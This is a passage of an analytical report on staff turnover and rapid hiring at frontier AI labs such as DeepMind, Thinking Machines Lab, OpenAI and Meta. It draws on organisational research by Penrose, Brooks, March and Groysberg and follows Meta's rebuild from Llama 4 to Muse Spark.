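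DeepMind probably gained specialists in large language models and in systems that handle images or sound as well as text, although Zeki reports a net loss. These specialists made up 19.2 percent of the people who left in the past year but only 15.6 percent of those who joined. If two people joined for each one who left, though, 200 recruits would have brought about 31 specialists, while 100 leavers would have taken about 19. The figures don't show whether the newcomers were as experienced as those who left.

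Tighter rules on publishing may have driven some researchers away. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the lab's recruitment and retention worsened over the same period. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 had expected to work in a research lab but then had to build products for Google.

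Wanting to publish is probably not the main reason people leave, because most of those who left in the past year went to labs that also keep much of their work secret. Anthropic took 25 percent of them, Meta 21 percent and OpenAI 14 percent. Wanting to publish could better explain some of the exits to new companies. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. But founders also gain control and a large ownership stake, which could explain these exits too.

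### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with a team of about 60, about 20 of them from OpenAI. Investors put in about $2 billion that July, at a valuation of $12 billion, before the company had released a product. They were paying largely for the founding team, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*.

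Tulloch left for Meta that October. When Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, at least two other researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were also leaving, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026).

The two companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati told staff that Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to the technology publication Core Memory. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati responded by dismissing him on the Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. Neither company nor Zoph gave Kahn and Goldman an on-the-record response, so it is not clear from the public record why the job ended.

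A former OpenAI researcher in contact with Thinking Machines staff thought money mattered most and described OpenAI's offers as "insane packages". The researcher also mentioned frustration over unclear product plans, but said the start-up had recently resolved it, and suggested that Simo may have wanted to damage the start-up's fundraising. All of this comes from one unnamed person. Zoph's reporting line at OpenAI offers a little more evidence about direction, since he was to report to Simo, who led product work, rather than to the head of research, Mark Chen.

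Lilian Weng resigned in July 2026, becoming the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. She said being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. By late August, Metz had moved again, to Meta, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. He had been back at OpenAI for about seven months.

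The seven people named in these reports are about 12 percent of the original team of 60, over about nine months. That rate is close to what the SignalFire figures imply for OpenAI or Meta, though unreported exits would raise it and later hiring would lower it. But here, four of the seven who left were co-founders.

Other young labs have lost founders. Three of the five founders of the French start-up H Company left, citing "operational differences". Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, lost another co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta in June 2025, after Meta had tried to buy the company.

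### OpenAI's research leaders

OpenAI gained from the troubles at Thinking Machines and DeepMind, but it was losing senior people too. In 2025 many of its researchers went to Meta. Keenable's *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind* lists 12 moves from OpenAI to Meta, ten of them in June and July 2025. An automated search tool compiled the list from news reports.

The departures of early 2026 had more to do with OpenAI's choice of projects. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had built the team behind its reasoning models, resigned in January after almost seven years. He wanted to pursue kinds of research that were hard to do at the company, according to NDTV Profit's *'Hard To Do At OpenAI'*.

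In March OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, as part of a shift towards business customers. Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, and Kevin Weil, who ran the OpenAI for Science group, resigned in April. Srinivas Narayanan, who led technology for business applications, announced his departure the same day, reportedly to spend more time with family. OpenAI moved the science group's work into other research teams, as reported in The Indian Express's *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from ‘side quests’*.

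Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Simo, the executive above Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, stepped down for health reasons that month, six months after OpenAI rehired the three.

*OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, counted at least 11 departures of senior executives and project leaders from OpenAI between April and July. The count includes three people who ran the Stargate data-centre project and then joined Meta, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI lost 11 research leaders.

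### Which departures the figures and headlines miss

Career profiles usually record that someone left a job, but not whether they resigned or the company dismissed them. The distinction can be unclear even with more information. Peebles, who led a product at OpenAI, resigned only after the company had closed it. Hassabis gave up a job but stayed at Google, so that is a change in leadership and should not count towards a turnover rate. Zeki's count excludes executives and managers, so it probably misses some of the year's most publicised exits.

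Lists of famous departures have the opposite fault, because they count too few people. Keenable's search found 43 moves between frontier labs by 38 researchers from February 2025 to August 2026. A second search with the same tool, *Meta absorbed the largest frontier-lab talent flow since 2025*, covered almost the same period and found 20. Both counts are very small compared with the 20,900 researchers and engineers in Zeki's analysis. At 21 percent annual turnover, a group of 1,000 would lose about 210 people in a year, and most of them would never appear in the news.

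### Reasons for leaving

People who resign usually want to stay on good terms with former colleagues, and employers prefer explanations that don't reflect badly on them. Unnamed insiders may speak more freely, but they can have grievances. Some people say very little about why they leave. Jumper, for example, praised DeepMind on leaving but gave no clear reason, according to Hindustan Times' *Nobel-winning AI scientist John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind*.

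Money is the easiest motive to document. Staff say unlisted shares helped draw people from DeepMind to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's stock-based pay cost an estimated $1.1 billion in its latest reported quarter, nearly two-thirds of its spending on personnel, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That averages more than $200,000 for each of its 5,300 employees over three months, though this is an accounting cost, not take-home pay.

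Amodei instead attributes Anthropic's success in keeping people to their belief in its mission. In 2025 he refused to match Meta's offers and said that several employees had turned Meta down for this reason. But Anthropic's shares were rising so quickly that employees who stayed were also very well paid, so the two motives are hard to separate. A source told Axios that Amodei has since worried privately that newcomers are joining for the money.

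Access to computing power helps explain why people leave start-ups for large labs. Established companies buy so many chips that suppliers give them priority, and a new lab may struggle to get enough for its experiments. Access to computing power explains moves between large labs less well, since Google designs its own chips and has vast computing resources but still lost Shazeer and Jumper.

A lab's current standing probably matters more in those cases. Michael Shamos, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that the flow was probably cyclical and that people wanted to work wherever the best model was. If so, DeepMind should find it easier to keep people after Gemini 4 than it did in the summer of 2026.

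Staff who disagree with a lab's direction have different complaints. Tworek wanted to do other research. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would leave more room for decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Others objected to how their work would be used. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal.

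Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* names three researchers who then quit over military work: Alex Turner in June, and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori in October. Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and gives staff ways to raise concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Hundreds of people signed, but only a handful are known to have resigned, which suggests that most people who object to a decision stay.

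A resignation is stronger evidence of principle when the person leaves the AI industry, because a rival's pay can't explain the decision. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the risks of AI and left the industry, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

Exhaustion can push people out of a large lab or into one. One DeepMind engineer said they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time and that people burn out under constant pressure to catch up. Google replied that the field was intensely competitive and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work. By contrast, Ramesh (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* that Weng left a start-up for a large lab after months of serious illness. Long hours may explain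 why someone wants to leave, but not why they choose another frontier lab, where the pressure may be just as great.

Some researchers also expect AI to take over much of their work and want to earn what they can first, according to Axios. Someone who expects only three more years of high pay has good reason to take the largest offer now rather than wait for shares to vest slowly. The labs' growing use of AI in research makes this fear reasonable, but there is little evidence that it causes departures. Axios names no researcher who moved for this reason, and quotes a financial adviser whose wealthy clients worry that their careers may not last.

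The same prospect attracts a few people. Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI, and Dean's new company aims to automate much of the cycle of experiments that researchers now run themselves.

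## What does research on organisations say about fast growth and turnover?

Fast hiring and frequent departures both leave a lab with many new staff. Since the 1950s, economists and management researchers have studied how this affects organisations, though mostly in banks, shops, factories and software companies rather than AI labs.

### How many of the staff are new?

Suppose a company starts the year with N employees. Over the year it grows by g and loses q of its original staff, both as shares of N. It then has (1 + g)N employees, and it has hired gN people to grow and another qN to replace the leavers. If nobody joins and leaves in the same year, the share of the staff with less than a year's service is

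(g + q) / (1 + g)

Zeki's average growth rate for Anthropic's researchers and engineers is 152 percent a year (g = 1.52), and its hiring ratios give a rough turnover estimate of 7 percent a year (q = 0.07). At these rates, a group of 100 becomes 252 after one year. Of these, 93 were there at the start and 159, or about 63 percent, are new. If the same rates held for two years and newcomers left as often as everyone else, only about 14 percent of the group would have more than two years' service.

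Growth accounts for nearly all of Anthropic's 63 percent share of newcomers. The share would still be 60 percent if nobody had left, and 69 percent if turnover had been three times as high. OpenAI grew 97 percent with 21 percent turnover, which gives a share of 60 percent. A company that didn't grow would have to replace 63 percent of its people in a year to match Anthropic's share. It would be much worse off, because it would keep only 37 of every 100 original employees, while Anthropic kept 93. A high share of newcomers therefore shows that a lab's experience is spread thinly, but doesn't show how much of that experience the lab has lost.

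### Can a company grow too fast?

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm's existing managers limit how fast it can grow, because they have to plan any expansion and bring in the new managers who will run it. Managers hired from outside may be able, but they have no experience of working together in that firm, and a firm that expands faster than people can gain this experience becomes less efficient. As the newcomers settle in, they take over some of the work and can help train the next group, so the need for experienced managers limits the speed of growth but not the firm's final size.

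Later researchers made this idea testable. *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?* (2018) describes the "Penrose effect" as a constraint on expansion over two consecutive periods, so a firm that grows very fast in one period should struggle to do so again in the next. Anthropic fits this pattern for a few months at most, since its hiring slowed in late 2024 but soon picked up, and its headcount doubled again. This doesn't refute Penrose, who argued that growing too fast makes a firm less efficient, not that it makes hiring impossible, but it does make headcount the wrong measure of the effect.

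Penrose wrote about managers. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, made a related argument about know-how, reputation and other things that a company has to build because it can't buy them. They compared research know-how to the water in a bathtub, with spending as the flow from the tap and knowledge going out of date as the leak. A company can raise its spending in a day, but its know-how takes time to build up.

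Dierickx and Cool also argued that hurrying is wasteful, an effect they called **time compression diseconomies**. Spending at a steady rate for two years adds more to a company's know-how than spending the same total in one year. In an invented example, if the know-how gained in a year rises with the square root of spending, and $1 billion a year for two years yields two units, then $2 billion in a single year yields about 1.4. For evidence, they pointed to studies from the 1960s and noted that crash research programmes are typically less effective than programmes that spend less each year over a proportionally longer time. They added that many capabilities don't show this effect.

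*Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018), a later simulation study, examines the productivity of the process, the length of its cycle, and limits on how much an organisation can absorb. Cycle length matters in AI because a full-sized training run takes a long time and later decisions depend on its results. A lab that doubles its number of researchers still has to wait for the run to finish before they can learn from it.

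The same theory also suggests how a lab that is behind might catch up. Dierickx and Cool argue that a leader's advantage is very hard to keep if its know-how decays quickly. Much of what a lab knew about training models in 2023 is probably of little use in 2026, so a newcomer has less to learn than the leader's years of experience would suggest. Dierickx and Cool add that a rival can find a substitute for what the leader has built. Canon, for example, designed copiers that needed less servicing, which made Xerox's large service network less valuable.

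### Why adding people can delay a project

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), he stated what is now known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called it an outrageous oversimplification, but gave three reasons for it. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, dividing the remaining tasks again wastes some of the work already done, and there are more people to keep informed.

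The last of these, coordination, grows fastest. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950, which is 110 times as many.

Brooks worked through an example in which three programmers have four months to do a job estimated at 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one, so they have two months left to do 9 person-months of work. The manager adds two people. If one of the original three spends the third month training them, only two people make progress that month. The team of five then has one month to do the remaining 7 person-months of work, so it misses the deadline.

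On these figures alone, the two extra people still help a little: five people need 1.4 months for the remaining work and finish after 4.4 months, while the original three would have taken five months. Brooks concluded that the larger team finishes no earlier because redividing the work and testing it also take time, but he didn't put a number on either. The example shows that new people help much less than a manager would expect. Whether they delay the project depends on how easily its work divides and how late they arrive.

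The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how much time Anthropic's experienced researchers would spend on training. If every two newcomers need a month of an experienced researcher's time, 159 newcomers need about 80 months. The 93 researchers who were there at the start have 1,116 working months between them in a year, so training would take about 7 percent of their time. If each pair of newcomers needs six months, it would take 43 percent. In practice, people who joined in January can help train those who join in October, which leaves less for the original researchers to do but means that some newcomers learn from people with nine months' experience.

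Reviewing work may be a bigger problem than formal training. A lab with 1.7 newcomers for each experienced researcher has relatively few people who have seen a failure like the one that stalled the K2 team's smallest model, and those people have more work to check. Unwritten knowledge spreads mainly when people work side by side, so a newcomer on a team of newcomers may not know there is anyone to ask.

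### When newcomers help

Penrose and Brooks treat newcomers mainly as a burden. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used a simple computer simulation to describe one way newcomers can make an organisation better informed, even if they know less than the people they replace.

In the model, reality is a list of 30 facts, each with a value of +1 or −1. Fifty people each hold a belief about every fact, which can be +1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. The starting beliefs are random, so on average they are wrong as often as they are right. The organisation also has a "code", meaning its procedures and received wisdom, which starts at 0 for every fact.

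In each round, people learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion and a person disagrees, that person adopts the code's view with probability p₁, which stands for how quickly the organisation socialises its members. The code learns too, but only from people whose beliefs match reality on more facts than its own do. If most of these better-informed people disagree with it about a fact, the code changes with probability

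1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ

where p₂ is how readily the code learns and k is the number who disagree minus the number who agree. If p₂ is 0.5 and dissenters outnumber supporters by three, the code changes with a probability of 87.5 percent. Nobody in the model can check reality directly, so people can also learn the code's mistakes. March ran each version of the simulation 80 times.

When nobody left, the organisation ended up with more knowledge if its members learned slowly from the code. Fast learners soon agreed with the code about everything, so their beliefs could no longer improve it. Slow learners kept their unusual beliefs for longer, which left time for the correct ones to be added to the code.

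March then gave each person a fixed chance of leaving in each round and replaced those who left with newcomers who had random beliefs. This turnover always reduced the average person's knowledge. If people learned slowly (low p₁), more turnover also left the code with less knowledge after 20 rounds. If they learned fast (high p₁), a moderate amount of turnover left it with more. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, but occasionally one was right about something that everybody else had wrong.

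Turnover mattered most when reality changed. When each fact had a 2 percent chance of flipping per round, the code of an organisation with no turnover improved for a while and then got steadily worse until it was no better than chance, because the members had all come to agree and no one was left to correct them. With 10 percent turnover per round, about five of the 50 people, the code stayed moderately accurate. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which added more realistic features to the model, also found that a little turnover was useful.

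AI changes quickly, so this version of the model most resembles a frontier lab. But a round in the model has no particular length, so the result doesn't mean that a lab should lose 10 percent of its people a year. The organisation also stays at 50 people, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when one triples in size. The benefit of turnover also depends on newcomers who think differently. March warned that it would shrink if an organisation recruited people whose beliefs were already close to its own, which may be happening at a lab that hires almost entirely from two or three rivals with similar methods.

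### What happened to star analysts who changed jobs

The best-known evidence on hiring stars comes from Wall Street. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 stock analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. An analyst counted as a star if the magazine *Institutional Investor* had ranked them among the best in their field. Analysts suited the study because little else changed when they switched employers. Most stayed in the New York area, covered the same industry and served the same clients.

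Forty-six percent of those who moved did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered five years later. About 36 percent left their new bank within three years, and another 29 percent left in the two years after that. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in less than an hour.

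*Can They Take It With Them?*, a later paper by Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), reports large differences around the average. The decline was steepest for analysts who moved to weaker firms and for those who moved alone. Those who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years and then recovered. Analysts who moved to a better firm, or who brought colleagues with them, showed no significant decline.

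This supports the idea that part of a star's success comes from the firm and the people the star works with. But some of the measured decline may have little to do with the quality of the research. The clients who ranked analysts also judged them on accessibility and service, so an analyst at a bank with a weaker sales force could lose votes while writing equally good reports. People also tend to become stars after an unusually good year, and their results would probably slip wherever they worked. Groysberg and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing movers with analysts who stayed, but some movers may have already expected to do worse.

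Hiring a star can also affect the people already there. Research summarised by IESE, a Spanish business school, found that analysts' stock picks became less profitable after their firm hired a star. The drop was larger when the star was more prestigious, and smaller for analysts who had high status themselves. But good colleagues seem to help one another. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make 'Star' Hires Pay Off* reports that analysts performed better and left less often when they had more high-quality colleagues, though strong analysts may simply choose strong departments, which would produce the same pattern.

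### What turnover does to whole organisations

*Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) combined 159 studies of turnover in whole organisations or units within them. Across industries, higher turnover went with lower performance, but the relationship was very weak. The correlation was −0.04, which means turnover accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in performance.

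The correlation between turnover and innovation was much stronger, at −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.33 to −0.14). Turnover still accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in innovation, but innovation is closer to what a research lab does than sales or profits are. The correlation with service quality was also stronger, at −0.22. An earlier analysis, *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013), found correlations of −0.08 for managers and −0.12 for measures of quality and safety (not AI safety). None of these correlations establishes that turnover is the cause, since people may leave because a company has stopped producing anything new.

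The 2016 analysis gives little support to the idea of an ideal level of turnover. Using data from 35 studies, Hancock and colleagues found a curved relationship between turnover and performance, and suggested that it might be an upside-down U, with performance best at moderate turnover. But the coefficient on the squared term was positive, which would normally mean that the decline in performance flattens out as turnover rises. At 0.004, the coefficient is also too small to matter much in practice.

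They had better evidence that departures come in clusters. Turnover correlated at 0.35 with other staffing changes, such as transfers, dismissals and other kinds of turnover. One explanation is that people who see colleagues find better jobs start looking for one themselves, and those who stay have more work. The departures of Adler and Pritzel soon after Jumper's would fit this, but a common cause, such as a bad manager or a rival's offers to several people at once, could also explain them.

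### Are AI labs different?

A lab can avoid much of Brooks's communication problem by dividing people into small teams. If 100 people work in ten teams of ten, there are 450 pairs within the teams and 45 pairs of team leaders. The total of 495 is a tenth of the 4,950 pairs there would be without teams. Open-source projects can divide the work further, because contributors who have never met can work on separate parts of a program. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in an online dictionary of programmers' slang, cites this way of working when it calls the law "not the whole story".

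Many of a lab's small experiments divide up in this way, but the full-sized training run doesn't, because its data, model design and machines all have to work together and one team's mistake can spoil the others' work. Small teams also compete for the same computing power, so someone has to decide who gets it. Treating a whole lab as either a crowd or a set of independent workshops would therefore be misleading.

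Shared code and written records also preserve some of what departing staff knew. A new researcher can read the scripts for an earlier run and see its results without finding the person who wrote them. AI assistants make this easier because they can search the code and explain it at any hour. The falling attendance at OpenAI's office hours suggests that assistants already answer some of the questions that used to interrupt colleagues. If so, training a newcomer takes less of experienced staff's time than Brooks assumed. But assistants also let newcomers produce far more code, which experienced staff may have to review. They could also speed up what March calls socialisation, because newcomers who take every answer from the existing code may be less likely to question it.

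Recruits from rival labs are a more serious objection. March's newcomers know nothing on average, and Brooks's have to learn the project from the beginning, but someone who has trained a frontier model elsewhere may know how to avoid a failure that the new employer has never solved. Hiring that person can save months of work and buy know-how that Dierickx and Cool thought a company would have to build. *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, concludes from American football that how much know-how carries over to a new employer depends on the job. A researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running probably carries over better than familiarity with one lab's software.

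Anthropic's record is another reason for caution. METR estimated that the company's research sped up while its staff was more than doubling each year. But METR attributed most of the speedup to AI, so the research might have sped up even more with slower hiring, or much less.

### Predictions for a lab that rebuilds in a hurry

Meta and xAI both recruited heavily when they were behind, so they are useful tests of these theories. If Brooks was right, the new hires should have further delayed the models already in development, but not necessarily later models planned around the new team. If Dierickx and Cool's argument applies, neither lab should have caught up with the leaders within a few months, even with much higher spending. If either did, that would be evidence that a lab can buy the necessary know-how, or that old know-how matters less than the theory implies.

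The Wall Street results suggest that people hired in groups will become productive sooner than people hired alone, and that many expensive recruits will leave within three years. Recruits from stronger labs will probably have the most trouble, because they give up better tools and colleagues. Departures will probably also come in clusters. March's model suggests some benefit from replacing people whose approach has stopped working, but only if enough of the old staff remain to pass on what the lab already knows.

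Labs usually hire in a hurry when their work is already going badly, so late models alone wouldn't show that fast hiring causes delays. Comparing actual release dates with those a lab set before the recruits arrived is more informative, especially if its computing power stayed about the same. It is easier to establish who left and how soon after joining.

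## What happened when Meta and xAI rebuilt their labs?

Meta and xAI each decided to rebuild their AI labs almost from scratch, Meta in the summer of 2025 and xAI in early 2026. Meta hired an outsider to lead the work and recruited dozens of researchers from rival labs. xAI lost all of Musk's co-founders and became part of SpaceX. Meta came close to the leading labs in about 15 months, while xAI was still behind in the summer of 2026.

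### Llama 4 and its test scores

Until 2025 Meta was best known in AI for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download, run and modify. It released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and said that Maverick, the mid-sized version, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of tests. According to *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026), users were openly disappointed, and Llama 4 did no better than average on almost every independent benchmark. Meta had also previewed a larger version, Behemoth, but released no new language model for the next year.

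The published scores caused a separate dispute because Meta had tuned versions of the model for particular benchmarks, reported their results, and then released a different version to the public. The company later admitted this, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit".

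Some critics went further and accused Meta of training on the test questions, which would let a model memorise the answers. According to Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, a Meta AI executive denied this in April 2025. LeCun's remark doesn't contradict the denial, because a specially tuned model may really be good at the task in the test, but Meta's users couldn't get that model.

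### The Scale AI deal

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion. It also hired Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then 28, as its first chief AI officer. Meta might spend $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about ten times the price of the stake, according to The Straits Times' *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026).

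Wang had run a data vendor but had never led the training of a frontier model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was betting that an outsider's urgency would achieve more than a senior researcher's experience, according to Soha's *Alexandr Wang dẫn dắt Meta phát triển AI*, a Vietnamese report based on the Financial Times. The two men later said on a podcast that the new lab began with one phone call. Meta's chief financial officer had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026).

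According to Fortune (2025), antitrust regulators find it harder to block a deal like this than a takeover because the buyer doesn't formally acquire the company. Microsoft had used a similar structure to hire Suleyman and his colleagues from the start-up Inflection. Meta's 49 percent stake in Scale carried no votes, so Meta had less formal control than a stake that size would normally bring. Scale could still sell to other labs, but Google and OpenAI soon said they would stop buying from it.

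On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. The division combined Meta's existing AI research and product teams with a new lab for the next generation of models. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, joined to run products and applied research.

By August Meta had recruited more than 50 researchers, at least 18 of them from OpenAI. The New York Times reported an offer of $250 million to a 24-year-old, with $100 million payable in the first year. Meta also had to keep its own staff from leaving. It moved nine people from an infrastructure team into the new division after some of them received offers from Thinking Machines Lab, according to *Meet TBD Lab, Meta's Superintelligence SWAT Team*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. A Meta spokesman said the company had already planned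 the move and the change in their pay.

### Four groups and the first exits

In August 2025 Meta split the division into four groups, its fourth AI restructuring in six months. Huang, in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, attributes that count to three people familiar with the plans. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* sets out the structure:

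| Group | Task | Head |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab (for "to be determined") | Training the largest models | Alexandr Wang |
| FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) | Longer-term research | Rob Fergus, with LeCun as chief scientist |
| Products and Applied Research | Putting models into Meta's apps | Nat Friedman |
| Infrastructure | Chips and data centres | Aparna Ramani and Amir Frenkel |

Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, became chief scientist of the whole division, according to Fortune (2025). So LeCun kept a title but lost standing to two much younger newcomers.

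TBD Lab's first job was a new version of Llama, which some staff called Llama 4.5. Jack Rae, a recruit from Google, led the project, and the newcomers worked on it with the existing Llama team. Meta never released a model under that name.

Some people left almost at once. Avi Verma, a researcher Meta had recruited from OpenAI, reportedly completed the paperwork but never started work, and Ethan Knight left within weeks. Rishabh Agarwal, another researcher, and Chaya Nayak, a longtime Meta employee who managed generative AI products, also announced that they were leaving. Wang responded to reports of trouble by writing on X that Meta was "only investing more and more" in the division, according to The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

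A few early exits would be normal for a group of this size, and the speed of these exits is more unusual than their number. SignalFire's retention figures imply that Meta loses about 20 percent of its hires a year, or about 10 out of every 50.

### What TBD Lab thought of Scale's data

In late August 2025, about two months after the deal, TechCrunch reported that relations between Meta and Scale were deteriorating. TBD Lab had begun working with Scale's competitors Surge and Mercor to train its models. According to TechCrunch's sources, the lab's researchers considered Scale's data low quality and preferred to work with the competitors.

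The Israeli business daily Globes summarised the account in *מטא השקיעה 15 מיליארד ד' כדי לגייס מנכ"ל וכעת פוזלת למתחרות*. The article cites an unspecified number of unnamed people familiar with the details. A Meta spokesman denied that Scale's product had quality problems. Scale referred reporters to its June announcement, which said the two companies would do more business together.

TechCrunch also reported that Ruben Mayer, a senior vice president Wang had brought from Scale, had left Meta after two months. It said Mayer supervised teams that handled data operations, and that some people said Mayer had not been involved in TBD Lab. Mayer replied that the job had been to help set up the lab with whatever it needed, and gave personal reasons for leaving, so the exit isn't good evidence of a quarrel over data.

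Meta's purchases from Surge and Mercor don't show that Scale's data was poor. Labs commonly use several vendors, and Globes notes that many observers thought Meta had invested in Scale mainly to get Wang. Still, the fact that Meta bought from Scale's competitors after paying $14.3 billion for half of Scale gives some support to the sources' account. Habit could also explain the researchers' choice, since they had come from labs with their own preferred suppliers. To settle the question, Meta would have to train the same model on equal amounts of each vendor's data and compare the results, and no such test appears in the reports.

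If the sources are right, Meta's largest outside investment, in Scale AI, brought it a leader and a recruiting campaign, but not the data its best researchers wanted. Scale's business with frontier labs was still shrinking, or at least changing, in December 2026, when the company cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves them, according to Mint's *Scale AI layoffs*.

### Job cuts, LeCun's departure and a second AI unit

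In October 2025 Meta cut 600 jobs in its older AI units but none in TBD Lab. LeCun resigned the next month. NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role* presents his resignation as a refusal to report to Wang. LeCun had also argued for years that language models were the wrong route to human-level intelligence, so a division devoted to building larger ones offered him little.

Wang also disagreed with other executives about TBD Lab's priorities. He wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first, while Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wanted models that would improve Meta's apps and advertising and learn from its users' data. Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company*, which summarises a New York Times report, describes an us-versus-them mentality in TBD Lab, whose staff sat apart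 from their colleagues, next to Zuckerberg's office.

In March 2026 Meta created another organisation, Applied AI Engineering, under Maher Saba, a vice president from its virtual-reality division. Saba reported to Bosworth, not Wang. One of its two teams built tools and the other produced tasks, data and evaluations for Meta's models. An internal memo called this a "data engine" and allowed up to 50 employees per manager, according to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*.

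Several news outlets took the new unit as a sign that Zuckerberg was sidelining Wang. They reported that some engineering teams and data work had moved out of Wang's control, and that he had complained to colleagues about Zuckerberg's tight control. Sources at Meta told NDTV that the new unit was meant to strengthen the superintelligence work and did not reduce Wang's role. Wang was still head of the division and presented its new models that October, which supports Meta's account on the main point. He may still have lost some control over data, which would be a notable loss because he had built his career on supplying it.

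In May Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10 percent of its workforce, and moved about 7,000 others into AI teams. Stan (2026) reports in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that the new unit had quickly grown to 6,500 people by June, including experienced engineers whom Meta had drafted to label data, and that many were in open revolt. Even Bosworth called the reorganisation "atrocious". Orosz (2026) argues in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* that Meta's leaders were wrecking an engineering culture that had worked well for two decades.

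At 50 people per manager, a unit of 6,500 would have only about 130 first-line managers. Penrose's argument about growth applies because those managers had to explain an unfamiliar job to thousands of people who hadn't asked for it. A year after buying nearly half of a data vendor, Meta was paying software engineers to do a vendor's work. It also had a disputed programme to record employees' computer use.

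### From Avocado to Muse Wonder

Meanwhile, TBD Lab was training a model code-named Avocado. The lab had finished pre-training by the end of December 2025 and planned to release the model in March. That month, the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed the release because Avocado did worse than the leading models on internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Meta released it on 8 April as Muse Spark.

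Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) states that the division had rebuilt its software and training methods "from the ground up" in nine months. Muse Spark was small by design, and Meta intended it as a test of those methods before larger training runs. It was Meta's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. It was also Meta's first model that outsiders couldn't download.

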